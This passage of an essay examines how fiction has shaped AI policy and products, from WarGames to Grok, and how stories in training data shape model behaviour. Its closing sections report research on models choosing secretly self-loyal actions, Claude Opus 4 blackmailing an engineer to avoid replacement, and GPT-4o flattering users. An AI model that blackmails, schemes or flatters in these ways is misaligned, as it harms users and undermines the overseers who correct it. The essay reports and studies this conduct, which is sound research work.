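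The NSA also had its own reasons to want the change. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a memo in which an NSA official wrote that his agency had "engineered" the directive to gain responsibility for the security of all the country's information systems. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, was a former NSA analyst. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives the rapid advance of microelectronics as the reason for the policy. That is weak evidence against the film's influence, since nobody would expect a president to cite a film in a national security directive. The film most likely hastened, and perhaps widened, a revision that officials already wanted.

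Mark Weinberg, a press officer who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that films did not change the president's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, which concerns computer security. Weinberg also agrees that Reagan brought up the film afterwards.

Later versions of the story claim more than the evidence supports. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, grew out of separate bills introduced in 1984, but BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* describes it as evolving from the directive. Congress disliked the directive and overrode much of it in 1987. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says that committees watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the hacking bills, so the film did play some part. But legislators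 also had a real case to consider. In the summer of 1983, the FBI had caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers breaking into computers, including one at Los Alamos.

Lasker says the message of *WarGames* was to keep people in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons. The directive dealt with intruders and did not address that question. The part of the film about handing a decision to a machine seems to have had the least effect on the policy the film is famous for inspiring.

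### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The case of President Joe Biden is much weaker, and it shows how quickly such a legend can form. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The day Biden signed it, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press story mentioning that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had watched it with Biden and said that if the president wasn't already uneasy about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

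Reed implies that Biden was already worried. The same Fortune story describes months of preparation, during which the president's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. The film opened in July, after the heads of the leading AI companies had visited the White House in May.

Two days later, Fortune reported that the film had "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club traced Biden's concern to the film in its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, though the article quotes Reed's remark in full. Nobody had produced new evidence. The film may have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but there is no sign that it changed anything in the order.

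### A voice that knows

Engineers have talked much more openly than politicians about the stories they had in mind. The computer in *Star Trek* answers spoken questions from anyone on the ship, and for years people at Google described it as their goal. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine, said he had been fascinated as a child by a machine that could answer any question, and told TechRadar in *Google* that the series had "shaped my thinking". At a festival in Texas in 2013, he called the *Star Trek* computer the destiny of search and, according to East Idaho News' *Forget Typing, Google Says Search Is Going to Be Like "Star Trek"*, said Google was building it. Another employee gave the same answer when a reporter for Slate (2013) asked about the company's plans for search. John Giannandrea, a senior engineer at Google, often cited Captain Kirk's computer as a reason for his early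 projects, according to Fortune (2015). In his farewell post, quoted in Fortune (2016), Singhal wrote that his dream computer was becoming a reality.

Amazon's executives have said much the same about the Echo, its smart speaker. Owners can set it to respond to "computer", the word the crew use on the ship.

This testimony is better than most because several people gave it independently, some while the work was still under way, but it was also good publicity. A search company would surely have tried to answer spoken questions once its customers carried phones, even if its engineers had never seen *Star Trek*. The show probably gave them a shared picture of the finished product more than a reason to build it.

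The *Star Trek* computer gives one spoken answer, and the crew usually act on it. A product built to resemble it encourages users to act on a single answer too, whereas a page of search results at least shows that there are several sources and that they may disagree.

Singhal's own example shows how much such a machine would have to do. *Google Search Future Channels 'Star Trek' Computer* (Boulton, 2011) reports that he dreamed of walking up to a computer and asking for the best time to sow seeds in India, given that the monsoon had come early. This is a request for advice, and a farmer might stake a year's income on the answer. The question leaves out the crop and the part of India, so a good adviser would have to ask about both.

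*Star Trek* portrayed computers as less trustworthy than its admirers believed them to be. In "Court Martial" (1967), the ship's computer holds a record showing that Kirk caused a man's death. Spock, the science officer, keeps beating the computer at chess. He programmed it himself and should never manage better than a draw, so he concludes that somebody has tampered with it. Poe had reasoned similarly about the chess automaton.

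### Voices that care and joke

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a new talking version of ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Johansson then said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the product, that she had declined, and that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew that voice, but said that it had hired another actress to record it before approaching Johansson, and that it had never meant to imitate her.

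Altman's post and his approach to Johansson are good evidence that he wanted people to connect the product with the film. They don't show how much the film affected the design, and OpenAI denied the most specific claim.

Samantha's appeal is that she seems to care about the man she talks to. Users who expect this of a chatbot may tell it more and may treat its approval as a friend's opinion. The product Altman was promoting ran on GPT-4o, the model that heavily flattered its users a year later, though OpenAI attributed this to changes in training. *Her* also contains a warning that the promotion left out. When the man asks Samantha how many other people she is talking to, he learns that there are 8,316 and that she is in love with 641 of them.

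The clearest statement of a debt to fiction comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. When it announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so the influence doesn't have to be inferred from timing or resemblance. xAI said Grok would answer almost anything, with some wit and a rebellious streak, and would even suggest what to ask, which it called the harder task. In Douglas Adams's novel, the makers of the computer Deep Thought also have trouble with the question, because they get an answer without knowing exactly what they asked.

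The Guide in Adams's novel is an odd model for a source of information. It is an electronic travel book, full of omissions and wild inaccuracies, that outsells a more respectable encyclopedia because it is slightly cheaper and has "Don't Panic" on the cover. A joking adviser can be less intimidating than a solemn one, and users may be less inclined to treat it as infallible. But they may also have trouble telling its jokes from its mistakes, and the company can pass off its mistakes as jokes.

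No experiment described here compares how people treat the same answer when it comes from a knowing, a caring or a joking machine, so these effects on users are likely but not confirmed.

### Fiction in research papers

Interviews and launch announcements overrepresent people who like talking about science fiction. Counting references in research papers avoids this problem. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, for six terms related to science fiction. They found 175 references in 83 papers, about 1.4 per cent of the papers searched. They read each reference in context and grouped the papers by themes that included new ways of interacting with computers, changes to the human body, and robots and AI.

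The count shows that science fiction rarely appears in this literature, but it is a poor measure of influence. It would have missed a paper that mentioned HAL without using any of the six terms. An engineer who entered the field because of *Star Trek* may not say so in a technical paper, and another may mention the show only to amuse the reviewers. Even a serious reference can simply illustrate something the writer already believed, as the monkey's paw did for Wiener.

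### Stories in the training data

Fiction can also affect AI without influencing its engineers, because language models are trained on text that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about whether machines will turn on us. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn how an AI is supposed to behave. If most of the AIs in its training text deceive their makers, the model might do the same when told that it is an AI.

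Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The training text about AI varied between models. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile machines such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

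The researchers then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| What the model read | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
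|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, and adding good examples helped far more. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They raised the rate of bad choices by only six points, to 51 per cent, and didn't raise it at all in situations the examples didn't cover. A model picking at random would make bad choices 50 per cent of the time, so the models may have had no preference rather than a learned preference for bad choices.

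Real chatbots get further training in how to behave. After a simple version of this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model given extra bad examples throughout its training also chose badly less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such examples only late in training, the harm could persist.

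The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction. The artificial documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news reports and lectures, and the filter removed factual writing about AI as well as stories. A safety researcher's warning might therefore affect a model as much as a novel does. Separating the two effects would require removing only the stories from one model's training data and only the factual discussion from another's. The experiment tested small models with multiple-choice questions, so it can't show what a large model would do when it could act. Because of the cost of training, the researchers didn't repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

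Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has blamed fiction more directly. In a test set at an invented company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In some versions, it learned from emails that the man about to wipe it was having an affair. In May 2026 the company said it believed the behaviour came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

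Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more careful technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They mainly blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations where the model could act. They think that without that guidance, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that, in a related test, an earlier Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a character.

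Training on fiction about AIs that follow Anthropic's principles reduced misbehaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories together with documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

These results are good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Nobody trained a version of Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. The 19 per cent figure reflects the documents as well as the stories, and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. They were also testing their own company's models.

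One of their most effective remedies was a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. It contained no stories about AI. About 3 million tokens of these conversations helped as much as some 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. Training the model to advise other people apparently improved its own behavior when it faced a dilemma.

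The anthropologist Beth Singler, who studied the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that users meet personas "designed in the light of those existing AI stories, even trained on them". She therefore finds it unsurprising that the personas seem to fulfil what the stories promised. She doesn't blame science fiction for this, and regards telling stories and being shaped by them as part of human nature.

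If she is right, a chatbot's resemblance to a fictional computer is poor evidence that the writer foresaw how machines would turn out, because the company may have copied the character or the model may have learned to imitate it. The same problem affects anyone who asks a chatbot about itself. If someone asks whether it is afraid of being switched off, it may answer like HAL only because HAL's lines were in its training data.
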